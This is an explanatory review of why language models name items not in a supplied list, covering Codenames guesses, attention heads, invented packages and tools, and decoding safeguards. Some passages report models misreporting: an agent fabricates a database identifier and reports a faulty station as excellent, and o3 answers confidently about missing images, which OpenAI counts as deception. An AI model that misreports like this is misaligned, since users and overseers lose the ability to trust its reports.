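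Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked models about it. They counted an attention head as copying when the piece of text it weighted most was also the piece the model was writing. In four families of models, only about 5% of heads did this regularly, and the paper calls these retrieval heads. The hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With its main retrieval heads switched off, a version of Llama 2 7B recommended going to the beach instead. Switching off the same number of other heads had much less effect. Like "orange" when it isn't on the board, the beach was a plausible answer that wasn't in the supplied text.

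Retrieval heads also matter when a model writes out its reasoning. Switching them off in a Mistral model made its step-by-step answers much worse but hardly affected answers it gave directly from stored knowledge. This may help explain why the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 never invented a word in Codenames, since reasoning that repeats the listed words gives a model more than one chance to copy them.

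The heads that do the copying change as the model writes. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an average of about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were copying at each step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads did so at some point. When they switched off up to 20 of the heads active at each step, accuracy on the hidden-sentence task fell from 100% to zero, even though other heads took over part of the copying.

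#### Picking the matching item

Copying a sentence is simpler than choosing a word that fits a clue. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-70B on tasks closer to Codenames, such as finding the fruit in a short list. They identified attention heads, which they call "filter heads", that give most weight to the items matching the request.

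To test what these heads do, researchers copied the heads' internal signal for "fruit" from one prompt into another that asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then favoured the fruit in the second list over the other listed items. The signal still worked 80% of the time when it came from a list with no matching item. A model may therefore search for a fruit in the same way whether or not the board has one.

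Blocking 79 filter heads, fewer than 2% of the total, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. These figures don't distinguish between choosing the wrong item from the list and giving an item that isn't on it, so they don't show whether the model started inventing items.

Checking a list seems to work differently from choosing from it. When the model only had to decide whether a matching item was present, blocking the heads identified for that task left accuracy at 98.6%. So if a model guesses "orange" and is then asked whether that word is on the board, it could correctly answer no even if the process that chose the word had failed.

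When the question came before the list, the model relied less on filter heads and more on marking each item as a match while reading it. Codenames programs could therefore produce different errors depending on whether the prompt gives the clue before or after the board.

### When stored associations outweigh the prompt

Experiments with false statements show that models sometimes answer from what they learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. The models gave the memorised answer, such as Warsaw, 24% of the time on average across six kinds of fact. The rate was 7% for company founders and 58% for official languages. Small models often didn't know the founders, so they had no memorised answer to give instead of the one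 in the prompt.

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. This could help explain why the largest Llama 3.1 model invented words in more Codenames games than the middle one. Rewording the question changed the rate by up to 95 percentage points in a single model, so any copying bonus must depend heavily on the prompt as well as the model.

Models also follow the supplied text less often when the stored fact is strong. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that a Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time when its stored knowledge was weak and 53.8% when it was strong. The same pattern appeared in all five models tested. If word associations work similarly, invented words should mostly be ones strongly associated with the clue, such as "orange" for "fruit".

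Measurements inside models fit both parts of the explanation. *ReDeEP* (2024) examined answers based on supplied documents and found that when models hallucinated, copying heads made poorer use of the documents and the layers that store knowledge contributed more. *SEReDeEP* (2025) treats this combination as the cause of such errors, although a correlation alone can't establish that.

Experiments that alter attention heads provide causal evidence. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that changing the strength of particular heads shifted the balance between memorised answers and false answers given in the prompt. The effect of a head varied with the subject of the question, especially in larger models. A head that helps a model copy city names might therefore do little to help it copy the names of fish.

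A false capital, unlike a Codenames board without "orange", contradicts something the model has learned, so a model that answers "Warsaw" may be correcting a mistake. The percentages from these experiments are therefore not estimates of how often models invent board words.

### Semantic leakage

Associations can also affect an answer when they are irrelevant to the task. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) calls this semantic leakage. In the title's example, a prompt mentions that someone likes yellow, and the model makes that person a school bus driver. The study found leakage in 13 models, using 109 examples about subjects such as animals, food and music.

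*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) set out to test whether smaller models leak less because they capture fewer associations. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that this work found more leakage in larger models. It also extends the idea to secret words. One model has to write an unrelated text without revealing the word, and a second model tries to detect the word's influence.

In Codenames the clue is supposed to influence the guess, so guessing "orange" for "fruit" is not leakage in this sense. Leakage could still come from the words on the board. For example, "spoon" might lead a model to guess "fork" even if the clue is unrelated to cutlery. Researchers could look for this in existing game logs by measuring whether each invented guess is closer in meaning to the clue or to a word on the board.

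### False memories of listed words

People also report words that were never on a list. In a procedure that James Deese introduced in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott developed in 1995, participants study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later remember seeing "sleep", which the list deliberately leaves out. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) gives about 55% as the classic rate of falsely remembering these missing words, called lures. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a later human study that found a rate of 70%.

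Similarity of meaning may be enough to produce this error. *The Geometry of Forgetting* used a model that represents each word as 1,024 numbers, with similar numbers for related words. The method accepted a word if it was close enough to the studied words, without checking whether the word itself was among them. Even with a cutoff strict enough to reject every unrelated word, it accepted 58.3% of the lures. This resembles the carp example with no copying bonus.

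#### Replications on language models

Language models do much better than people on this test. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave models 120 words from eight lists and asked which test words they had seen. De Langis and colleagues gave six other models twelve lists and asked 168 questions, with 30 variations of the prompt. In the table, the results for GPT-4.1, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B come from Cao and colleagues, and the rest come from de Langis and colleagues.

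| Model | Type | Lures accepted | Other absent words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | commercial | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | open | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | open | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | open | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma2-27B | open | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | open | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | open | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | open | 0% | 0% |

Gemma2-9B made the kind of error people make, accepting unlisted words that were related to the list but no unrelated ones. Qwen2-7B accepted related and unrelated words at about the same rate, so association doesn't explain its errors.

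Qwen2-72B is the most informative case because it also played Codenames. It rejected every lure here, but in Hakimov and colleagues' experiment it invented words in 16.2% of its games, more than any other model ranked. A model can evidently be very good at recognising that a related word is absent and still name unlisted words when it has to choose. This fits the finding that choosing and checking rely on different heads.

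The comparison with human memory is limited because people in these experiments must remember the list, while the model still has every word in its prompt and could look each one up. Human Codenames players can also see the cards, so the error rates from these experiments are weak evidence of how people would play the game.

#### Removing the ability to look words up

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested models that keep two records of a prompt. One is a cache through which attention can look up individual words, and the other is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. The six models in this test rejected every lure when they had both records, but accepted between 29% and 99% of lures when they had only the summary, a situation more like that of people. With only the summary, Qwen3.5-4B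 accepted 87% of lures but only 10% of unrelated absent words.

The summary seems to preserve what the list was about but not exactly which words were on it. It could also mix up parts of words, so a model that has read "sunflower" and "moonlight" might accept "sunlight" as a word from the list. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% or 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts.

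These results show what association does without exact lookup, but not that lookup fails in ordinary play. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that removing one record puts a model in an unnatural state. The separation was also less clear in some models. Falcon-H1-7B, for example, accepted 60% of lures with the lookup cache alone. The Llama and Qwen2.5 models that played Codenames have no such summary, so any weakness in their copying must have another cause.

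### Stale items come from the wrong copy

Guessing "apple" again after it has left the board probably has a different cause from guessing "orange". Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly changed the value of a variable in a prompt and asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that guessed "orange" in the fruit game, made 333 errors, and every wrong answer was a value that appeared in the prompt. In 331 cases it gave an old value of the same variable, and in the other two it gave a different value.

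The model still had the right information when it made these errors. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. When the model answered wrongly in a related test with dialogues, the classifier gave the correct value an average probability of 84.8%. The model's attention favoured old values more when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. In the small model Pythia-160M, removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of the errors, while removing random heads corrected 8.7%.

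In other studies, models also often gave old values, but the studies disagree about how often models gave values that were absent from the prompt. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, examined 9,753 errors in which models failed to give the latest value. In 56.1% of them, the model gave an earlier value of the same variable, and in only 0.2% it gave a value from outside the prompt. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that absent values became increasingly common as the number of updates grew. They tested up to 400 updates for each of 46 variables, far more than in a game of Codenames. Their results with few updates are therefore more relevant, and those errors were mostly values that had been replaced recently.

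Old values in a prompt reduce accuracy more than the prompt's length does. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), five small models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly when nothing else in the prompt competed with the right answer, and 25% to 52% when something did. Earlier copies of a Codenames board could compete with the current one in the same way.

The strongest models still make such errors when they have to work out the current state. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked 40 questions about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 correctly and Opus 18, but both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state.

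In these tasks a new value replaces each old one, but in Codenames nothing replaces "apple" when it leaves the board, so the model has to detect that the word is missing from the latest list. Invented guesses such as "orange" seem to come from a failure to copy from any board, while stale guesses such as "apple" seem to come from copying an old one. Strengthening the copying signal could therefore reduce invented items without reducing stale ones, and might even produce more stale ones, which is a good reason to count the two separately.

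### An experiment that would test the account

Testing the account on Codenames would require an open-weight model, since researchers need access to its internal components. Qwen2-72B would be a good choice because it invented words so often. The experiment could have four steps:

1. Replay the turns in which the model invented a word at temperature 0, along with similar turns in which it chose a listed word.
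2. Remove the board from the prompt and record how strongly the model associates each candidate with the clue.
3. Put the invented word on the board in place of an unrelated word, such as "orange" in place of "tax", and measure how much its score rises. The rise is the copying bonus.
4. Find the copying and filter heads on other boards, then strengthen them in the failed turns and weaken them in the successful ones. Do the same with random heads for comparison.

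If the account is right, the model should invent a word when that word's association with the clue exceeds the listed words' by more than the bonus. Strengthening the heads should make the model choose listed words again, and weakening them should make it choose unlisted words that fit the clue. If the bonus is just as large in the failed turns and the associations are no stronger, the account is wrong or incomplete.

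A small bonus could still come from either misreading the board or neglecting the instruction. To tell which, researchers could measure the bonus twice on the same board, asking the model once for a word from the list and once for any word that comes to mind. If the bonus is about the same both times, the model is probably neglecting the instruction.

The word lists from the memory experiments would make useful boards for this test. Each list was built around a word it leaves out, so researchers could use a board with "bed", "rest" and "dream" and a clue such as "slumber" to measure how often a model guesses "sleep". For commercial models, they could at least repeat such boards many times and count how often adding the missing word changes the guess.

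## Invented names in deployed software

An invented word in Codenames loses a team a turn or a game, but in deployed software the same error can break a program or produce a false report. Researchers can count many of these errors automatically, because a program can check whether a named package or tool exists. The lists vary more than Codenames boards do. The prompt usually includes a list of tools but not a list of software packages, and sometimes the list is empty.

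### Software packages

Programmers install packages, or bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. Only 7% of the output contained explicit install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages the task required, once with its own code in the prompt and once with the original request. They then compared every name with lists of the two registries' packages from January 2024. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were not listed.

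On average, 5.2% of the package names given by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. All three commercial models came from OpenAI. The thirteen open-weight models were mostly small, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, which they say hardly affects accuracy. The main danger is that an attacker can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code.

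An invented package name falls between a false statement of fact and an invented board item. The package registry is usually not in the prompt and would hardly fit, since PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. The model has to rely on what it learned in training about which packages exist, and *PackMonitor* (2026) accordingly classes an invented package as a factual hallucination. But a program can check the name against a complete list, as it can with a board word.

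Some evidence suggests that gaps in memory lead models to invent names. All 16 models invented more Python packages when the task concerned a recent topic. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that, in code from real chatbot conversations, module names occurring in hundreds of snippets were never invented. Both results fit Kalai and colleagues' account, in which models make more errors about facts that rarely appear in their training data.

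Missing knowledge only partly explains these inventions, because a model can sometimes reject a name that it would itself have produced, as with the word lists in the memory experiments. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three recognised their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid.

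Most of these errors recur when the prompt is repeated. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

#### Measurements from 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November.

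| Model | Type | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | commercial | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | commercial | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | commercial | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | commercial | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The comparison with 2024 is also inexact despite the shared prompts, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code, while many of the names in the older study came from asking the models directly.

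Import statements can inflate the count of invented packages, because the name in the code can differ from the name of the package. A programmer installs Pillow, for example, but writes "import PIL". Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many correct import names as inventions. Removing them, along with other false positives, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) shows a similar effect in a test of eight models, including the very small Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-1.3B. The eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, but counting modules that come with Python as inventions would raise the figure to 32.3%.

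Many of the names that really don't exist differ only slightly from registered ones. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from a registered package. Some may be misspellings, like "cusion" for "cushion" on the fruit board. Others may be close to a real name by chance, because the registries contain so many names.

A registry also differs from a Codenames board in that anyone can add names to it. Of the 2,282 distinct names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 within about six months. Whether a name counts as invented can therefore depend on the date. Churilov counts a name as invented if it was unregistered when the model wrote it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts packages registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, on the grounds that the model can't have learned about them.

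A package that exists may still not be the one the model needed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the hallucinated names already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Simply checking that a package exists would not have caught these names.

### Tools listed in the prompt

A tool is a function that a program lets a model use, such as a weather lookup. The program lists the available tools with their descriptions, the model replies with a tool's name and some arguments, and the program runs the tool. Choosing a tool is much closer to Codenames, because the model can read the whole list before it chooses.

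*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) separates calls to non-existent tools from calls that give a real tool the wrong arguments. The first category includes both fabrications such as "wipe_disk" and near misses such as "read_files", so it is broader than the strict definition of an invented item. Calling a real tool that isn't available at the current step is a separate error, similar to guessing a word that has already been removed from the board.

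*MCP-Bench* (2025) measured how often models' tool calls named a tool that was not available. Twenty models worked on 104 tasks, each with more than 100 irrelevant tools added. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 named unavailable tools in 0.0% of their calls, GPT-4o in 1.1%, Llama-3.1-8B in 3.9% and Amazon's Nova Micro in 4.0%. The average across all twenty was 1.3%.

That is a low rate for such a long list, but an agent may make many calls in one task, and the errors add up as they do over a Codenames game. If 1% of calls contain an error and errors are independent, about 18% of 20-call tasks will contain at least one. The consequences depend on how the program handles the invented name. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which offered models between 28 and 128 tools per task, found that leading models rarely named tools that didn't exist. It suggests that a wrong name is more likely to hurt the final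 result than an error inside a real tool, because the real tool's error message may help the model adjust.

Broader definitions give much higher figures. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents. This is weak evidence of how often agents invent tools, because the figure counts runs rather than individual calls and covers more than invented names. The proposed remedy checks a call's assumptions against the agent's actual environment, not just the tool's name.

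#### Reasoning training and missing tools

The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 never invented a word in the Codenames experiment, but in *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning made models more likely to invent tools when the right one was missing. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judge classed as tool hallucinations.

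| Model | Version | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | trained to call tools without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

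The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same data and rewards and differed only in whether they had to write out their reasoning first, so reasoning is a more likely cause of the jump than training in general. Training the original model on mathematics problems, without tools, also raised its rates. After the reasoning training, its scores on two general tests of instruction-following fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, so a broad decline in instruction-following can't explain the result.

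These percentages do not measure how often models invent tool names. In the test with an irrelevant tool, a model that called the calculator for a weather question counted as hallucinating, although the calculator was on the list. The prompt that Yin and colleagues reproduce for reasoning models in this test also pushed them towards the error by telling them to think and then make a function call. In the test without tools, the request named the missing tool, for example by asking the model to use "get_restaurant_address". *Importing Phantoms* would call this an induced hallucination, because the user supplies the false name.

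The results may be consistent with those from Codenames. A Codenames player who thinks longer can always find a legal word, but when no tools are available, any tool the model names is off-list and the only correct response is to decline. Training that rewards completing tasks may make a model better at finding a valid choice when one exists, but worse at declining when none does. Yin and colleagues tested only open-weight models, most of them small, so it is uncertain how far the effect extends to the largest commercial ones.

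### Database entries, documents and products

A model can also choose a real tool but pass it an invented identifier. It could make the same error when ranking documents by number or recommending products from a catalogue. If it ranks documents numbered 1 to 20 and includes number 23, a program can detect the invented item without reading the documents.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes such an error in a system for analysing factory data. The agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, had twelve tools that accepted any text as an identifier. When asked about quality problems at the factory's bonding station, it made up a plausible identifier for the station. The database search returned no records, and the agent interpreted this as no failures. It reported that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of quality problems on the line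 that week.

In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers. The experiment covered only one model and one system, so the result can't be generalized to all databases or catalogues. An invented identifier can be more harmful than an invented tool name because a program usually rejects a tool that doesn't exist, while a search for a non-existent identifier can run normally and return an empty result that looks like an answer.

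### Questions about missing images

Sometimes the input itself is missing. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, the reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the non-existent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports these results as deception rates of 0.87 and 0.09.

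According to the system card, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to avoid this error by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, some with important content removed, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. The test that produced the lower rate closely resembles part of this training, so the improvement may not carry over to every kind of missing input.

The improvement also did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was at first more likely than earlier models to answer questions about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such a prompt cannot report that the image is missing.

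Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found much higher rates than OpenAI's 9% in a test that covered 20 categories of image, from medical scans to everyday scenes. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other commercial models described absent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions that researchers commonly add when testing models, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. These differences show how much the rate depends on the questions and the prompt.

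These answers are hallucinations even under the narrow definition, and they don't seem to be ordinary guesses. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt didn't mention that it was missing. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, and it named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer. A patient whose skin photograph fails to upload could be told that it shows melanoma.

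### Scale and real use

The harm such errors do depends on how often the situation arises and how often the model fails in it. OpenAI's test measures how often a model answers when an image is missing, but not how often users forget to attach one. Data from real use can help with this. In samples of real traffic before release, OpenAI found GPT-5.2 deceptive 1.6% of the time. That figure includes false claims about tool results and fabricated citations, so it can't be compared directly with the rates for missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes taking anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2 and having the newer model rewrite the last answer. OpenAI warns that the results are imperfect, partly because what people ask changes over time.

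If a service answered a million programming questions a day and its models invented packages as often as those in Churilov's study, about 21,000 to 34,000 answers a day would name a package that doesn't exist. But the rate depends on what people ask. The models in the study invented 2.3% to 3.1% of packages for questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% for tasks that a language model had written.

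*WildCode Revisited* gave five newer models prompts from real conversations. The models named 403 distinct Python modules, 47 of which (12%) did not exist. This percentage counts each module once, however many answers it appears in, and the prompts had all previously led to insecure code. Field data like these show that the errors occur outside the laboratory, but they are less useful for finding the cause because the task, the list and the wording of the prompt all change at once.

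### Open-weight and commercial models

In Codenames, invented words ended 7.8% of open-weight models' games and 2.7% of commercial models' games. The gap was wider for package names in 2024, when open-weight models invented them about four times as often as commercial models. Churilov's results show no such gap, but they include only one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2. Its identity is slightly uncertain because some of the service's replies during the test period carried the name of a newer version.

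*MCP-Bench* allows a broader comparison because it tests twelve open-weight models and eight commercial ones. The open-weight models named unavailable tools in 1.4% of calls on average, and the commercial ones in 1.2%. The medians are further apart, at 1.1% and 0.65%, but both differences are small compared with the variation within each group.

Size may explain part of the 2024 gap in invented package names between OpenAI's models and open-weight ones. That study compared OpenAI's leading models with open-weight models that could mostly run on a single powerful computer. Very small models still do badly. In the 2026 test of eight models, nearly half of the packages that Qwen-1.5B named did not exist. But size doesn't predict the rate reliably. The open-weight model with the lowest rate in 2024, at 13.6%, was also the smallest, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model. In *MCP-Bench*, Nova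 Micro, a commercial model, had the highest rate of unavailable tool names, while the open-weight GLM-4.5 had a rate of 0.3%, lower than OpenAI's o3.

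## Experiments on preventing invented items

Large models and commercial models can still choose words that are not on the list, so developers who need a legal choice every time have to add a safeguard. A program that holds the list can block unlisted words while the model writes, score each listed word, or reject an unlisted answer and ask again. Blocking and scoring prevent all invented words, and retrying removes most of them. Developers can also train a model to avoid the error, but the benefits are less certain.

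### Blocking tokens that lead off the list

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for every token that can't lead to an allowed output, then scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. For a list of words, the program finds the allowed tokens in a prefix tree, in which words that start with the same tokens share a branch.

If a board has only three words, "apple", "organ" and "spoon", and the model splits them into app/le, or/gan and sp/oon, the tree has three branches.

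| Written so far | Allowed next | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | app, or, sp | ban, gra, the |
| or | gan | ange, chard |
| organ | end of answer | ic, ist |

The model can start to write "orange" but can't finish the word because the program blocks "ange". The program has to rebuild the tree whenever the board changes. If it keeps the branch for "apple" after that word has left the board, the model can still write "apple".

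Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, point out that this method is short-sighted, because it removes only the tokens that would break the rule at once, without checking where the others lead. Suppose the clue is "fruit" and, without a constraint, the model would answer "orange" (which is not on the board) 60% of the time, "apple" 30%, "organ" 1%, "spoon" 1% and something else 8%. The token "or" then has a probability of 61%, because it begins both "orange" and "organ". At temperature 0 the model writes "or", can continue only with "gan", and so guesses "organ", although it rated "apple" thirty times as probable.

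### Effects on answer quality

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens can't make the right answer less likely if the constraint allows that answer and the prompt, format and reasoning stay the same. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to the right answer. Scaling up the allowed tokens means dividing their probabilities by *Z*ₜ, so if the right answer had probability *P* without the constraint, it now has probability

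*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ).

No *Z* is greater than 1, so the result is at least *P*. If "apple" is the right answer in the example, *Z*₁ is 0.92. Assuming that the model always follows "app" with "le", *Z*₂ is 1, and the chance of "apple" rises from 30% to 33%. The chance of "organ" rises from 1% to 66%, but most of that increase is probability that had gone to "orange", which was also wrong.

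The researchers tested the idea on open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some constraints only fixed the format, while others also ruled out impossible answers. In one task, for example, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. With the same prompt and format, constrained models consistently matched or beat unconstrained ones. Ruling out impossible answers helped more reliably than fixing the format, with gains of up to 17.4%. In one version of the four-name task, models reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to a second step that extracted the answer. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

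Lee and colleagues found a small loss instead. They compared free answers to maths, science and logic problems with answers in formats such as JSON, a notation that software can easily read. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59.4 points lower on maths when the researchers enforced the XML format, so a constraint can occasionally cause a large loss in a particular model.

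*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that rigid output formats can harm small models more than large ones. A model with fewer than three billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid format forces those steps into fields designed for software. The output can then follow the format correctly and still contain the wrong answer.

Nguyen's and Lee's groups agree that the wording of the prompt matters more than blocking, but they disagree about whether blocking helps. Their scoring may explain part of the difference. Nguyen's group marks a correct answer wrong if a program can't extract it, so a constraint that prevents formatting errors raises the score. Lee's group searches even badly formatted replies for the answer, which leaves fewer errors for a constraint to fix. Lee's group also constrained the model's visible reasoning, whereas the proof assumes that the reasoning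 doesn't change.

For Codenames, these results suggest letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final word. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating reasoning from formatting. A second request for the formatted answer can do this, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the number of tokens. Turning on the constraint after the model finished reasoning added fewer than 15 tokens. Neither group tested Codenames, where a one-word answer needs far less formatting than JSON.

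Constrained decoding requires control over how the model picks its tokens, so users of commercial models depend on what the maker offers. Lee and colleagues could enforce only JSON output on the non-OpenAI commercial models in their study. That is enough for a short list, because a JSON specification can limit a field to a fixed set of values.

### Scoring the listed words

With a short list, a program can avoid the "organ" mistake by comparing whole words. It multiplies the probabilities of each board word's tokens and picks the word with the highest product. The table shows the chance of each answer in the three-word example at temperature 1. For scoring, the table assumes that the program draws a listed word in proportion to its probability instead of always picking the highest.

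| Method | apple | organ | spoon | orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30% | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| Blocking token by token | 33% | 66% | 1% | 0% |
| Scoring whole words | 94% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

*Communicate to Play* used this method with Llama 2, always taking the most probable word, and compared the guesses with those of people playing Codenames Duet, a cooperative version of the game. Llama 2 generally matched the human guesses less well than a much simpler program did. That program represents each word as a series of numbers and picks the remaining board word whose numbers are closest to the clue's, so it can't invent words either. Training on records of human games raised its agreement with the human guesses from 43.2% to 60.5%.

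Scoring 25 words takes little computation because the calculations share the same prompt, but scoring every package in a registry of hundreds of thousands would be slow. Scoring can also favour some words for irrelevant reasons. A word that the model splits into many tokens may get a low score because its probability is the product of many numbers below 1. If the model would have written "Apple" with a capital letter, a program that scores only "apple" leaves out that probability. The program also needs access to the model's probabilities, and if the task calls for reasoning, it has to let the model write that out before scoring.

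### Checking the answer and asking again

Stephenson and colleagues used retrying, which works with any model because the program only has to check the finished answer against the board.

Retrying works well if the failures are independent. If 5% of answers are off the list, three attempts in a row will fail about once in 8,000 requests. But if an attempt that follows a failure has a 50% chance of failing, three in a row will fail about once in 80.

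Failures tend to repeat, as in Llama-3.1-70B's loop about snow and Spracklen and colleagues' test of invented package names. At temperature 0, an identical prompt should produce the same answer, so the program has to change something. It can name the rejected word, explain that it isn't on the board and print the current list. Removing the rejected answer from the conversation may also help if the model is imitating it. If the retries run out, scoring the listed words is better than picking one at random, because the choice still depends on the clue.

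#### Programs that learn to recognise illegal moves

In many games, checking a move requires a program that encodes the rules. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash write such programs itself. They note that illegal moves caused 78% of the model's losses in a Kaggle chess competition.

The researchers removed any list of legal moves from the games, so the model's code had to determine which moves were legal. The model wrote one function to propose moves and another to check whether a move was legal. The system ran the code in ten copies of a game and stopped a run when the code made an illegal move. It then showed the model up to five of the failures, and the model revised the code. This process took 14.5 rounds on average.

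Lou and colleagues report that the finished code prevented all illegal moves in 145 games. In those tests, the code itself probably proposed the moves. When Gemini proposed the moves and the code checked them, some illegal moves still got through in seven of sixteen single-player games. The table shows the share of illegal moves in six of these games and the average for all sixteen, calculated from the published rates of legal moves.

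| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | With the checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| Rush Hour | 17.8% | 2.8% |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| Minesweeper | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Sokoban | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Lights Out | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Average of 16 games | 5.9% | 0.6% |

The checking code also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score in the single-player games from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two-player games against Pro, Flash with the code won 56.3% of the time and Pro won 38.2%.

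The researchers excluded Codenames because its players answer in free text. Clues are hard to check, but a guess can simply be looked up in the list, so code that checks guesses would be simpler and less likely to contain mistakes.

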